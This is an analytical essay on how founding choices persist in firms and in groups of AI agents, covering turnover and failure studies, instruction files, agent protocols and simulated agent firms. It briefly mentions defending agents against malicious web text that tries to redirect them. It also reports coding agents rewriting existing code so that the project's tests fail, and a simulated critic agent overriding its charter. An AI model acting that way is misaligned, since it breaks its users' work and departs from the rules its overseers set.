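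Changing a core feature can harm an organization by disrupting its routines. People have to learn new procedures, working relationships break up, and managers spend time reorganizing that they would otherwise spend on customers. One change also tends to require others. At Tarn Instruments, for example, changing the two-signature rule would mean changing the order form, the software and the audits.

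Change can also violate what members expect the organization to be. Someone who joined a startup because it felt like a family may feel betrayed when the CEO starts managing by written procedures, even if the procedures work well. Hannan and colleagues note that earlier studies of newspapers, wineries, airlines and other industries mostly supported inertia theory but concentrated on disrupted routines. They argue that violated expectations matter at least as much.

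The two explanations make different predictions. If disrupted routines are the main problem, hiring an outside CEO should be about as dangerous as changing the employment model. If violated expectations are the main problem, changing the employment model should be worse, because employees care a lot about their terms of employment.

The benefit of the new arrangement may outweigh the harm done by changing. But Baron and colleagues suggest that a firm can sometimes do better by sticking to its second-best model than by repeatedly switching to whichever is best at the moment.

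### Who leaves when the model changes

In *Labor Pains*, Baron and colleagues tested whether employees leave when a firm changes its employment model. They used 327 yearly turnover figures from 101 firms in the Stanford project, each of which had reported its turnover for at least one year from 1991 to 1995. On average, about 13% of employees left each year. They counted how many of the model's three parts (why people stay, how the firm selects them and what controls their work) differed between the founder's model and the current CEO's.

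The analysis used the square root of turnover because a few firms had very high turnover. In the simplest version of the analysis, the predicted square root was 2.594 for a firm that had not changed its founding model, plus 0.660 for each part of the model that had changed. Squaring the total gives the predicted turnover.

| Parts of the model changed | Square root of turnover | Predicted annual turnover |
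|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.594 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 3.254 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 3.914 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 4.574 | 20.9% |

Turnover is therefore about 14 percentage points higher in firms that completely changed their model. The article gives a difference of only 3.92 points because Baron and colleagues mistakenly squared the increase by itself (3 × 0.660) instead of squaring the two totals and subtracting.

The coefficient barely fell, to 0.644, with controls for the founder's model and for the firm's size, age, industry, funding and changes of CEO. It was still 0.523 with a further control for the CEO's current model, and it was highly significant in every case.

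The results for new CEOs fit the idea of violated expectations. Taken alone, a change of CEO added 0.687 to the square root of turnover. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the employment model, this fell to 0.280 and was no longer statistically significant. Employees seem to leave mainly because the model changes, and less because there is a new boss. There was also weak evidence that turnover rose more when the first CEO changed the model than when a successor did. Perhaps employees feel more let down when the person who made a promise breaks it.

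Turnover also seemed to depend on which model a firm left and which it adopted. It was especially high in firms that gave up the star or commitment model for an unusual combination, and in one firm that moved from star to bureaucracy. It was low in one firm that moved from bureaucracy to engineering. But the last two findings each come from a single firm, so they are anecdotal even if they are statistically significant.

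Baron and colleagues had no record of who left, so they inferred it from how long current employees had been with each firm. For each part of the model that had changed, the share of employees with six months or less at the firm was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years was about 4.6 points lower. These differences remained after they accounted for recent turnover. If the people leaving had mostly been recent hires who didn't fit the new model, the share of veterans should not have been lower. The researchers conclude that those who left were mainly long-serving employees.

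That is probably right, but a firm with few veterans may also find it easier to change its model, because fewer people object. The pattern is also consistent with either disrupted routines or violated expectations, since veterans have both the most to unlearn and the firmest expectations. If they leave, the firm loses the people best able to teach newcomers the old model, which could make the change hard to reverse.

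The evidence on revenue growth is weaker than the article's conclusion suggests. Among 54 firms with complete data, those with higher turnover grew more slowly. For a firm otherwise expected to have revenue of about $16 million after two years, 10 extra percentage points of turnover was associated with about $3 million less. But firms that had changed their model grew slightly faster than others with the same turnover. This difference was not statistically significant, but if the estimate is right, it would roughly offset the slower growth associated with the extra departures. So the study links turnover to slower growth, but it does not show that changing the model made firms grow more slowly.

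### Failure, listing and market value

Five years later, Hannan and colleagues asked whether changing the employment model made a firm more likely to fail. Their main analysis covered 154 firms, of which 28 failed between the first interviews and June 2001. They counted a firm as having failed if it shut down, vanished without a trace or was sold in what the press or industry analysts described as a failure. The people who judged these sales did not know the firms' employment models.

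The researchers estimated each firm's hazard of failure, the rate at which firms still in business fail. Their equation multiplies each of a firm's characteristics, such as its industry, its revenue and whether its model has changed, by a coefficient, adds up the results, and raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that total to get the hazard. The coefficient for a changed model was 1.18, so changing the model multiplied the hazard by e to the power of 1.18, or about 3.3.

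Suppose a firm with its original model has a 0.2% chance of failing each month. Its chance of failing within five years is about 11%. If the monthly chance were 3.3 times as high, the five-year chance would be about 33%.

The researchers also looked at how soon firms went public and, for the 42 that did so during the study, how fast their market value grew. All the figures below are relative to firms that neither changed their model nor hired an outside CEO. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

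| What changed | Hazard of failure | Rate of listing | Monthly growth in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment model only | 3.3 times* | 0.6 times | 5% lower* |
| Outside CEO only | 0.9 times | 1.6 times | 1% lower |
| Both | 3.1 times* | 1.4 times | 3% lower* |

The results supported the predictions about failure and market value. Contrary to prediction, neither kind of change had a detectable effect on how soon a firm went public.

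Hannan and colleagues calculate that, after three years, the difference in monthly growth would leave a firm that kept its model worth about 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that changed it. Rigoglioso (2007), writing for Stanford's business school, repeated this as a valuation nearly six times lower. The calculation assumes that every month's loss carries forward in full, but in the researchers' own equation about 2% of the difference (on a logarithmic scale) fades each month, which lowers the ratio to about 3.6. Even that is a very large difference to establish with data from only 42 firms.

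The article's abstract also states that hiring an outside CEO slowed the growth of market value, but the estimates show a significant slowdown only in firms that had changed their employment model too.

Only 18 firms hired an outside CEO and kept their model, which is too few for the comparison with outside CEOs to show, as intended, that violated expectations matter more than disrupted routines. The data are consistent with an outside CEO cutting the hazard of failure to a sixth or raising it almost fivefold. We can be fairly confident that firms that changed their model failed more often, but not that hiring an outside CEO is less dangerous than changing the model.

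### Did changing the model cause the trouble?

The researchers did not know when a firm had changed its model. This is a serious problem for the study of turnover, which covered the years leading up to the interviews. Some employees may have left before the model changed, and a firm that was losing people might have changed its model to stop them from leaving.

Baron and colleagues reply that nobody they interviewed mentioned changing the model because of turnover. They also argue that some of the changes would have been strange ways to keep people, since a firm that is losing engineers is unlikely to turn to autocratic management to retain them. This is reasonable, although a desperate CEO might tighten control to save money and accept that people will leave.

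The study of failure gives stronger evidence, because a failure in 1999 can't have caused a change of model that the researchers had recorded in interviews in 1995. But a firm could have been in trouble before the interview, changed its model as a result and failed later because of the original trouble. Hannan himself gave this explanation some support when he told Rigoglioso that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and that interviews suggested they sometimes did so under pressure from investors during a financial crunch.

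The researchers' checks make it less likely that trouble explains everything. In the turnover study, the effect of changing the model remained after they accounted for layoffs, lawsuits, financial losses and changes of executives. In the failure study, they found that only industry, age and revenue helped predict which firms would change their model, and they had already accounted for all three. But revenue is a crude measure of trouble, since a startup can have rising sales and still be running out of cash. The researchers also found no revenue figure for about a third of the months and treated revenue in those months as zero.

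Hannan and colleagues' cleverest reply uses stock prices. Firms that had changed their model showed no detectable difference in value on their first day of trading, but their shares did worse afterward. Hannan and colleagues reason that if these firms had some other weakness, investors should have noticed it at the start and paid less. If investors couldn't see the weakness, it is hard to explain why the shares did worse later. This reply is less decisive than it seems, because a weakness can be hidden at first and come to light as a company publishes its results.

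A separate problem is that the equation estimates 21 effects from only 28 failures. The threefold increase is therefore very imprecise, and the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 9. Statistically significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate the effect.

The finding that no commitment firm failed needs similar caution, because only 11 firms began with that model. Across the whole sample, about 18% of firms failed. If commitment firms had run the same risk, there would still have been about an 11% chance that all 11 survived.

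This also limits what founders can learn from the study. Hannan warned, in Rigoglioso's account, that moving from a star or commitment model to a bureaucratic or autocratic one is dangerous. The turnover results partly support that warning. But no commitment firm in the sample made such a move, and none of the four that changed to some other combination failed. The threefold increase in the hazard of failure comes entirely from firms that began with other models.

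### When the founder is the carrier

Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession*, followed a much larger sample of 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 folded by the end of that period. They examined what happened when a founding editor or publisher left. The editor chose the articles and set the tone, while the publisher managed the money and the printing.

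A magazine's hazard of failure was about 1.7 times as high after a founding editor left. It was about 1.4 times as high after a founding publisher left, but that increase was not statistically significant. Haveman and Khaire conclude that editors mattered more, since they gave a magazine its beliefs and voice. That is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

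They also expected founders to be hardest to replace at magazines with a cause. They measured ideology by counting words that expressed strong commitment in the opening statements of 120 magazines. Religious and social-reform magazines scored as strongly ideological, and literary, medical and farming magazines as weakly so. Losing a founding editor did more damage at the strongly ideological magazines, presumably because a successor with the same zeal was hard to find. Ties to a church, college or learned society may have reduced the damage at these magazines, but the evidence for that is weak. Their results label the ideology scale from 1 for high to 3 for low, which would reverse the finding about ideology. The label is probably a mistake, since their discussion is consistent throughout, but it leaves some doubt.

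A founder can leave without the founding pattern changing. Abbe trained his successors at Zeiss, and they kept to his methods after he was gone. At a small antislavery magazine, the founding editor may have been the only person who maintained the pattern, so it was lost when the editor left. This may be why founders' departures harmed magazines, while hiring an outside CEO had no clear effect on Silicon Valley firms that kept the same employment model. But some editors may have quit because they saw that their magazine was already about to fold.

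The magazine data also suggest that not every change is dangerous. Each change in how often a magazine appeared was associated with a hazard of failure about 14% higher, while each move to another state was associated with a hazard about 5% lower. Readers will notice when a weekly becomes a monthly, but they may not care much where it is based.

### Changing what a pattern is for

Organizations can also change a founding pattern without dropping it. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied a social venture (a business with a social purpose) whose founders left soon after starting it. They used ethnography, the close observation of people in their own setting, to examine how members dealt with one another and with the new leaders.

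De Cuyper and colleagues found that the founders' imprint survived because the venture's members reinforced it from the bottom up. The venture also took on new imprints after its founding period, through processes they call imprint reforming and imprint coupling. The result was a "sedimented" imprint, in which newer layers settle on older ones. The original imprint remained, but its function and expression changed.

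Tarn's two-signature rule began as a way to save money, but its purpose could change while the rule stayed the same. A later CEO with plenty of money might keep it because the second signature gives senior managers a chance to teach junior ones how to judge a purchase. A researcher who checked only whether the rule was still in force would miss the change, and one who asked only what it was for might think the founders' rule had disappeared.

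De Cuyper and colleagues studied only one venture, and its recent hires may have chosen it because they already shared its founders' aims. If so, hiring, as well as reinforcement, would have helped maintain the imprint.

Managers can also reshape an imprint deliberately by retelling the organization's history. In *Managing history*, Sinha, Jaskiewicz and colleagues (2020) traced four decision-making rules, which they call strategic guideposts, at New Zealand's Gallagher Group from 1938 to 2015. Managers used stories about the company's past to change how much each rule counted and which decisions it covered, rather than simply obeying or abolishing the rules.

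Sinha and colleagues identified four ways of doing this. Tarn's managers could use all of them:

- Prioritizing gives one rule more weight than another. Managers recall how the founders once drove all night to repair a customer's scale, and conclude that serving customers quickly matters more than checking every purchase.
- Suspending sets a rule aside for a time. They point out that the founders ignored the two-signature rule after a fire in the workshop, so Tarn can do the same in a crisis.
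- Constraining limits the decisions that a rule covers. They explain that the founders were worried about expensive equipment and never meant the rule to apply to office supplies.
- Expanding applies a rule to new decisions. They argue that founders who were so careful with money would also have wanted two people to approve every software subscription.

In each case, the managers can present the change as loyalty to the founders, much as the Zeiss foundation does when it amends Abbe's statutes. If changes are dangerous mainly because they violate expectations, doing so should be safer than announcing a break with the past. It would do less to prevent disrupted routines, because people still have to learn the new procedure however managers present it.

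We can't tell from Gallagher's history whether the stories made change safer. The company survived, but Sinha and colleagues did not compare it with similar companies that changed their rules openly. Its managers may also have made their decisions for ordinary business reasons and found a suitable story afterward. A better test would be to follow firms making similar changes, some in the founder's name and some as a clean break, and count how many veteran employees leave each.

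## Where founding choices are stored in a group of AI agents

A new employee can ask colleagues how a firm does things, but a new AI agent usually starts with no memory of earlier work and can draw only on its model's training and what the software lets it read. A founding choice can therefore outlast the agents that worked under it only if something outside those agents preserves it.

Suppose Tarn Instruments now uses a group of AI agents to order its parts, and the manager who sets up the group wants two agents to approve every purchase above fifty dollars. Her rule could be stored in five places.

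| Carrier | Who writes it | How it reaches new agents | What can alter it | What remains if someone deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and instruction files | The agent's maker and its users, sometimes agents | The software loads the same text every time | Anyone who can edit the text | Work that agents did under it, and their notes |
| Roles and approvals in the scaffold | Developers, or agents if the system lets them propose rules | The software applies them to whichever agent has the role | A change to the code or settings | The habit, if notes or past work still show it |
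| Shared memory | Mostly agents | Agents load or search the notes | Edits, summaries and size limits | Whatever agents have copied elsewhere |
| Work products | Agents and people | Agents read them as examples | Later work | Any instructions that describe the same practice |
| Instructions to newly created agents | The agent that creates them | The creating agent copies or rewrites them | Each rewording | The new agents' work, and the creator's own instructions |

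### The same rule in five places

The system prompt is the obvious place for the manager's rule. With commercial coding agents, the maker writes the system prompt and users add an instruction file for each project. Xu and Wu explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) that the software gives the agent this file at the start of every session, so each new agent gets the same words. But the model that interprets those words may change. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice about instructions that users wrote for earlier models. An instruction meant to correct a weakness in an earlier model becomes an imprint if users keep it after the weakness has gone.

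The manager could also program the ordering software to reject any order with fewer than two approvals, which would enforce the rule even on an agent that had never read it.

If the software rejects an agent's order, the agent might record in the shared memory that orders need two approvals. The coding agent Claude Code keeps similar notes for itself. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it loads an index at the start and reads more detailed files when it needs them. The notes last until the user or the agent edits or deletes them, but if the index grows too long, the software drops everything past the limit the next time it loads the index, including notes that are still useful.

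After a few months Tarn would also have hundreds of completed orders with two approvals each. An agent looking for an example would probably copy the format, even if nobody had told it the rule.

Finally, an agent that creates another agent has to give it instructions, and it might pass on the manager's exact words, shorten them or leave them out. These instructions are probably the least reliable way to copy a rule, unless a developer has written a fixed template for them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

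### How far the comparison with firms goes

These carriers roughly correspond to the mechanisms at Zeiss. Roles in the scaffold resemble Abbe's early decisions about how to divide the work, and instruction files resemble his statutes. Past work takes the place of role models, and notes and task instructions take the place of teaching.

Teaching is the weakest match. Max Fischer kept the judgment he developed during two years of daily questioning by Abbe, but in the agent groups discussed here, the underlying model doesn't change as the agents work. So whatever an agent learns from a note is lost when its session ends, unless the next agent reads the note too.

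Copies of an AI model can share information much more completely than people can. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, point out that people lose information when they hand over work, because much of what they know is hard to put into words. Copies of one model can pass on their complete working state, including whole documents and every intermediate step. But agents are not yet good at working together. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because they lost context in handoffs.

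Agents also have no careers to protect when a developer deletes a role such as reviewer. Vested interests, one of Stinchcombe's reasons why old forms survive, should therefore matter only among the people who run the group. The developer who designed the roles, for example, might still defend them.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, concludes that groups of agents are only partly like organizations. They divide work, coordinate it, repeat routines and produce results that no single member could. But Liu attributes these patterns to "context architecture", which includes prompts, memory, tools and permissions, rather than to motivation, identity, trust and socialization. For example, a reviewer agent reviews because its prompt and permissions make it do so, not because it wants to uphold the standards of a profession. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable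 agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, similarly argue that systems of agents are fundamentally different from human organizations, although organization theory can still help people design such systems.

Liu's evidence includes a simulation of 8,000 tasks across seven ways of organizing agents, and runs with real AI models. Arrangements that imitated human organizations often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information. This finding supports Liu's design advice more directly than the claim about what sustains the patterns. A better test of that claim would be to replace all the agents and keep the context, then do the reverse. If Liu is right, the pattern should survive the first change and disappear after the second, apart from anything the model learned in training.

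### When instructions and past work disagree

To test what agents do when two carriers of founding choices conflict, Xu and Wu built 40 small programming projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might require the simple "print" command for status messages while the code used a logging system. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

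The agents' choices matched the instruction file 90.1% of the time and the existing code 4.2% of the time. Claude Code usually followed the file even though it pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that malicious text on a web page can't redirect an agent. When Xu and Wu added one sentence giving existing code precedence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, which fits their explanation. The result also shows that past work can effectively pass on founding choices when no instruction outranks it.

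The result resembles Zucker's experiment, in which people gave more weight to an estimate when it came from someone who held an office. In both cases a pattern persisted partly because of its formal standing. But agents can be right to follow the file when it conflicts with the code, because a team may write down a new convention before anyone has updated the code to match.

### How instruction files change over time

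Findings differ on how often developers revise their instruction files. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 files from 1,925 public software projects and found that developers had worked on 59% to 67% of the files more than once, depending on the coding tool. But Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) describes another study in which most rule files of one type did not change.

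The samples probably explain much of the difference. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues picked projects that had attracted some public interest and already had agents contributing code, so the developers of those projects had more reason to maintain the files.

Early instructions tend to survive in both kinds of project. A file that nobody revises keeps all of them, and developers who do revise a file mostly add to it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues checked 100 revisions by hand and found that 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) followed lines that had become wrong because the code they named had moved, and found that these lines survived later edits to the same files.

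*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects and found that, on average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Developers were less likely to delete an instruction the longer it had been in the file.

Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they added an instruction, and then don't dare remove it. In this model, the hazard of deletion for an instruction of age *a* is roughly

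h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a),

where ρ(a) is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the chance that it is unnecessary. Age is the number of times developers have saved a new version of the file since adding the instruction. The estimates imply that ρ halves about every three versions and that developers would never individually delete about three-quarters of instructions.

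Testing the instructions by removing them one at a time wouldn't solve the problem, because two of them may have the same effect, and removing either would seem harmless while the other remained. A maintainer who wanted to be certain would have to test every combination. The median file had 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations.

Older instructions may be safer for reasons other than forgetting. Suppose a quarter of all instructions are mistakes that developers soon notice, and the rest are worth keeping. The hazard would then fall with age in almost the same way, because only good instructions would be left. Chakrabarti tested one version of this explanation and found it fit poorly, but this simple mixture would be harder to rule out from the curve alone.

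Other evidence favors forgetting as the explanation. Developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if they better remember why they wrote them. Chakrabarti also had AI models maintain prompts for artificial tasks over 51 rounds. Without comments explaining the instructions, the prompts ended up 211% larger than a reference version. With comments, they were only 1.4% larger and worked equally well. Abbe's commentary on the Zeiss statutes could have served the same purpose, since a later manager who knows the reason for a rule can tell when it no longer applies.

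Developers sometimes clear out old instructions, usually all at once. Rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file accounted for about two-thirds of the deleted instructions. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through such a rewrite, the median size fell by 73%, and the files then grew faster than before. A rewrite may therefore replace one founding pattern with another.

The survival of instruction files is weak evidence that they are useful. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study in which instruction files did not generally help agents complete more tasks and raised costs by over 20%.

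### Turning experience into standing procedures

Agents can also create rules after the group has started work. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a team of coding agents turn repeated problems into standing procedures called protocols. A protocol specifies when it applies, who is responsible, what evidence they must provide and what happens if they don't. Any member can propose one. It needs at least two supporters and two approvers, although the system can supply missing approvals if a proposal has waited long enough. Once a protocol is adopted, the software enforces it.

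In the main experiment, three AI models each worked on ten software projects under four conditions. The researchers ran each combination three times, for a total of 360 runs. They grouped related tests into requirements and counted a requirement as met only if the team's shared version of the software passed all of its tests. The table also reports cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

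| Condition | Requirements met | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Team of eight with shared work and peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| Structured team, in which a formula chooses each member's next action | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| Structured team with Relic | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

Du and colleagues emphasize Relic's gain of 5.7 percentage points over the structured team. That is the right comparison for measuring what the protocols added, because the structured team differed from the Relic team only in lacking them. But the ordinary team did slightly better than the structured one, so Relic beat the ordinary team by only 3.8 points, though it used less than a sixth as many tokens.

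One protocol required members to check any change to a shared interface (the part of a program that other parts rely on) against a written specification and fresh tests. A member proposed it at step 12 of 336, after repeated failures. The team adopted it at step 21, amended it at steps 33 and 59, and was still using it at the end. Across 60 runs with two of the models, teams adopted 405 protocols, and 393 were still in force at the end. These agents seemed as reluctant to drop rules as the developers who maintain instruction files, although the runs may have been too short for many rules to become outdated.

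The researchers then tested whether the gain could outlast the original members. They gave protocols from earlier teams to new agents starting a different product. These agents had none of the earlier teams' code, private notes or message history. Their products passed 25.4% of the tests without inherited protocols, 34.6% with the protocols as text, and 41.2% with the same protocols enforced by software.

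The gain therefore survived complete turnover. The difference between text and enforcement is less certain, since the data are consistent with an advantage of 0.7 to 15.6 points. The difference makes sense, though, because an employee at Tarn can overlook a page in the handbook more easily than an ordering system that won't proceed without a second signature.

This experiment is better evidence that inherited rules can help newcomers than that newcomers will keep them. The researchers froze the protocols, so the new agents couldn't revise or abolish them. The protocols were also useful in the new project, and a sensible team might have adopted similar ones anyway. To demonstrate an imprint, the researchers would have to put new agents in a project where an inherited protocol did harm and let the agents decide whether to drop it.

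### Firms of agents over fifty simulated years

In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) simulated a firm of AI agents from 1990 to 2040. Its charter defined sixteen personas, including a chief executive, a chief scientist and market specialists. One persona, the Red Team, attacked every proposal. The firm's long-term memory was a list of lessons called the Playbook. The charter also made reinvention the default, so anyone who wanted to keep the existing business had to argue for it.

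The fifty years were divided into nine eras, each starting with a briefing that was supposed to contain only facts known by then. Three departments proposed strategies, the Red Team criticized them, and the chief executive decided what the company would become. An AI judge then scored the decision and added lessons to the Playbook. From the second era on, every department had to cite a lesson or argue against one. The judge compared the first six eras with real history and the seventh with the market in September 2026. The last two eras were forecasts.

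Ghosh ran the simulation four times, which produced 36 decisions. The scores below are averages for the six historical eras, out of 100.

| Run | Lessons in the Playbook | Main subject of the lessons | Changes of company identity, out of 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40 | Technology and markets | 8 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 9 | Markets and buyers | 8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 9 | Buyers, regulated work and evidence | 8 | 62.5 |
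| 4 | 15 | How to test a business idea | 3 | 66.0 |

In the fourth run, the Red Team set numerical conditions for abandoning each project. One was to stop if fewer than 3 of 10 support managers confirmed that they had recurring incidents. The board adopted such conditions in every era, ran small manual trials, and refused to build software until a trial had passed. The firm treated the web and machine learning as options for later and built no product in fifty simulated years.

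It nevertheless had the highest average score. The judge rewarded discipline and penalized decisions that seemed to rely on hindsight, and a firm that commits to very little is unlikely to be penalized for hindsight. The score did not measure whether the firm had reached the most valuable part of the market. The critic had also overridden part of the charter, since the firm kept its identity in five of the eight transitions even though reinvention was supposed to be the default.

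Ghosh concludes that the content of the memory determined what kind of firm each became. The three firms with lessons about markets changed their business in every era, while the firm with lessons about testing kept one method throughout. This is plausible, because departments had to base their arguments on the Playbook. But the judge wrote the lessons after seeing what the firm had done, so a firm that kept running trials would accumulate lessons about trials. The critic also worked differently in the fourth run, and four runs are too few to separate its effect from that of the memory.

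The fourth firm also had little turnover. Its departments and Red Team each kept one record of their work throughout the run, so the critic that set the first conditions was effectively still there in 2040. The first run is a better test of stored memory, because each agent started with only the shared files. In that run the Playbook helped preserve the practice of changing the business, which the charter also required.

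A serious problem is that the models were trained on text about later history. The model playing a company in 1996 had training data about Google, as did the model judging it. Scores rose over the six historical eras in every run, but this may reflect hindsight rather than learning from the Playbook, because the judge also tended to find more hindsight in the decisions with higher scores. Even a briefing with no later facts can reveal which developments became important through what it includes. In the fourth run, the briefing for 1990 highlighted the proposal for linked documents at the physics laboratory CERN that became the World Wide Web, though someone writing in 1990 would have had little reason to single it out.

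This problem affects the scores more than the finding about the frozen firm, because that firm did very little with whatever it knew. It could help explain why the other firms kept changing, since advance knowledge of the next big technology is a good reason to abandon the current one. Even so, the firms often failed to act on the changes they recognized. In all 24 historical decisions, the judge scored the firm higher for recognizing the coming change than for choosing what to build. In the first run, for example, a department proposed ranking web pages by clicks in 1996, but the board chose a document exchange closer to the firm's existing business.

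The later runs were probably not independent of the first. The second firm used the first firm's company names for four eras, and the fourth firm began with the same name too. Ghosh thinks the later agents could probably see the first run's files. If so, the first firm's work products accidentally passed its founding choices to the later agents.

### A team of a thousand agents

Some real agent teams are now much larger than these simulated firms. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The work took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An earlier team of dozens of agents had needed 11 days to produce the first such proof.

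A shared database can carry early choices, such as how to name intermediate results and how to divide the proof, to every later agent. An invalid step fails the computer's checks no matter how many agents have copied it, but a clumsy way of organizing the proof can last until the end if it is valid.

By Stinchcombe's definition, though, a team that exists for 30 hours to finish one proof is closer to a campaign committee than to an organization. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a longer project, in which dozens of agents produced about 43.1 million lines of computer-checked mathematics in 24 days. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout, so some of the founding choices may have lasted because the same people were still in charge.

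## Whether early norms persist in populations of AI agents

Agents that run on the same AI model tend to behave alike, so a habit that survives complete turnover in a group of them may be the model's default rather than an imprint. Researchers can check for this more easily with agents than with firms, because they can start many copies of the same group and change only one thing about how each begins.

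### A test in four steps

A complete test for imprinting would go as follows:

1. Vary one founding condition between groups that are otherwise the same.
2. Remove that condition.
3. Replace the members.
4. Check whether the groups still differ.

Suppose Tarn Instruments starts twenty groups of purchasing agents. The prompt requires two approvals for each order in ten groups and one in the other ten. After a month Tarn deletes the rule from every prompt, then replaces all the original agents one at a time. If the groups that began with the two-approval rule still ask for two approvals more often than the others do, the founding rule has left an imprint. If all twenty groups now ask for one, the rule worked only while it was in force or while the original agents remained. If all twenty ask for two, the model probably defaults to two approvals, and the founding rule made no difference.

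Many simulations of agent groups change too much at once for such a comparison. In Ghosh's simulated firms, for example, even the underlying model changed after the first run. The experiments below are better controlled, but most were designed for other purposes and omit at least one step. The table lists the steps in each experiment before its final comparison.

| Experiment | Varies a founding condition | Removes it | Replaces members |
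|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | Only slightly, by chance | No, the market rules stay | Yes, when they go bankrupt |
| Donation game | Only by chance | Gradually, as early agents drop out | Half in each generation |
| Fishery | Yes | Yes, agents can rewrite their first norm | No |
| Naming game | Yes | Yes, as memories of it run out | No |
| Opinion groups | Yes | Yes | No, but agents have no memory |
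| Rule learners with limited lifespans | No | Yes, as the first agents die | Yes, all of them |
| Public goods game | No | No | A third |
| Agents that check each other's work | Yes | Yes | One or both |

### Shared ancestry without shared behavior

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents answer arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. An LLM, or large language model, is the text-trained AI model that most AI agents like these run on. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, which were altered copies of one short ancestor prompt.

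Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token cost one unit. Agents in that market initially used about 309 tokens per question, a rate that would have bankrupted a typical agent within five rounds. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using an altered copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, didn't communicate, and never learned how the market paid them.

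The researchers also ran a neutral condition without money, in which altered copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two random agents each round. They ran each condition ten times.

| Average result | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per question, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
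| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The prompts that survived in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while those that survived in the token market included "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy collapsed in the token market because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right.

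A founding lineage consists of all agents whose prompts descend by copying from one agent in the first population. In the token market, an average of 93% of the final agents came from a single lineage, and in eight of the ten runs all of them did. This does not show that the founder's influence lasted, because a shared lineage means only that the prompts descend from the same original, and the model changed the text with each copy. The agents' behavior also changed: by the end, accuracy had fallen by nearly three-quarters and token use had roughly halved.

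Ancestry also inevitably becomes somewhat concentrated when a population fills its vacancies by copying. Even in the neutral condition, where success played no part, only about a third of the lineages remained after 25 rounds. With enough rounds, chance alone would leave one. In the accuracy market, by contrast, agents from about five lineages all ended up accurate because they faced the same fines.

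The founder of a winning lineage may have used fewer tokens than the other founders from the start. Its descendants would then have inherited this trait, but the averages can't show whether that happened. The researchers could test this by comparing each founder with its own descendants, or by starting some populations from a terse ancestor prompt and others from a wordy one.

The difference between the two markets isn't an imprint either, because the rules that produced it were still in force at the end. A more informative experiment would switch every population to the neutral condition after 25 rounds and measure how long the difference lasts. The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the model tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. If so, the silent prompts from the token market might gradually become wordy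 again after the switch.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) also found this kind of drift in chains where each agent rewrote a text and passed it on. Small biases added up, and texts moved toward "attractors", the states that repeated rewriting tends to produce. The attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, so a founding text may lose some features faster than others.

### Generous and ungenerous beginnings

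In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents learn from their predecessors' strategies. Twelve agents played a donation game in which the recipient got double what the donor gave. The group does best if everyone gives generously, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. The richer half survived into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

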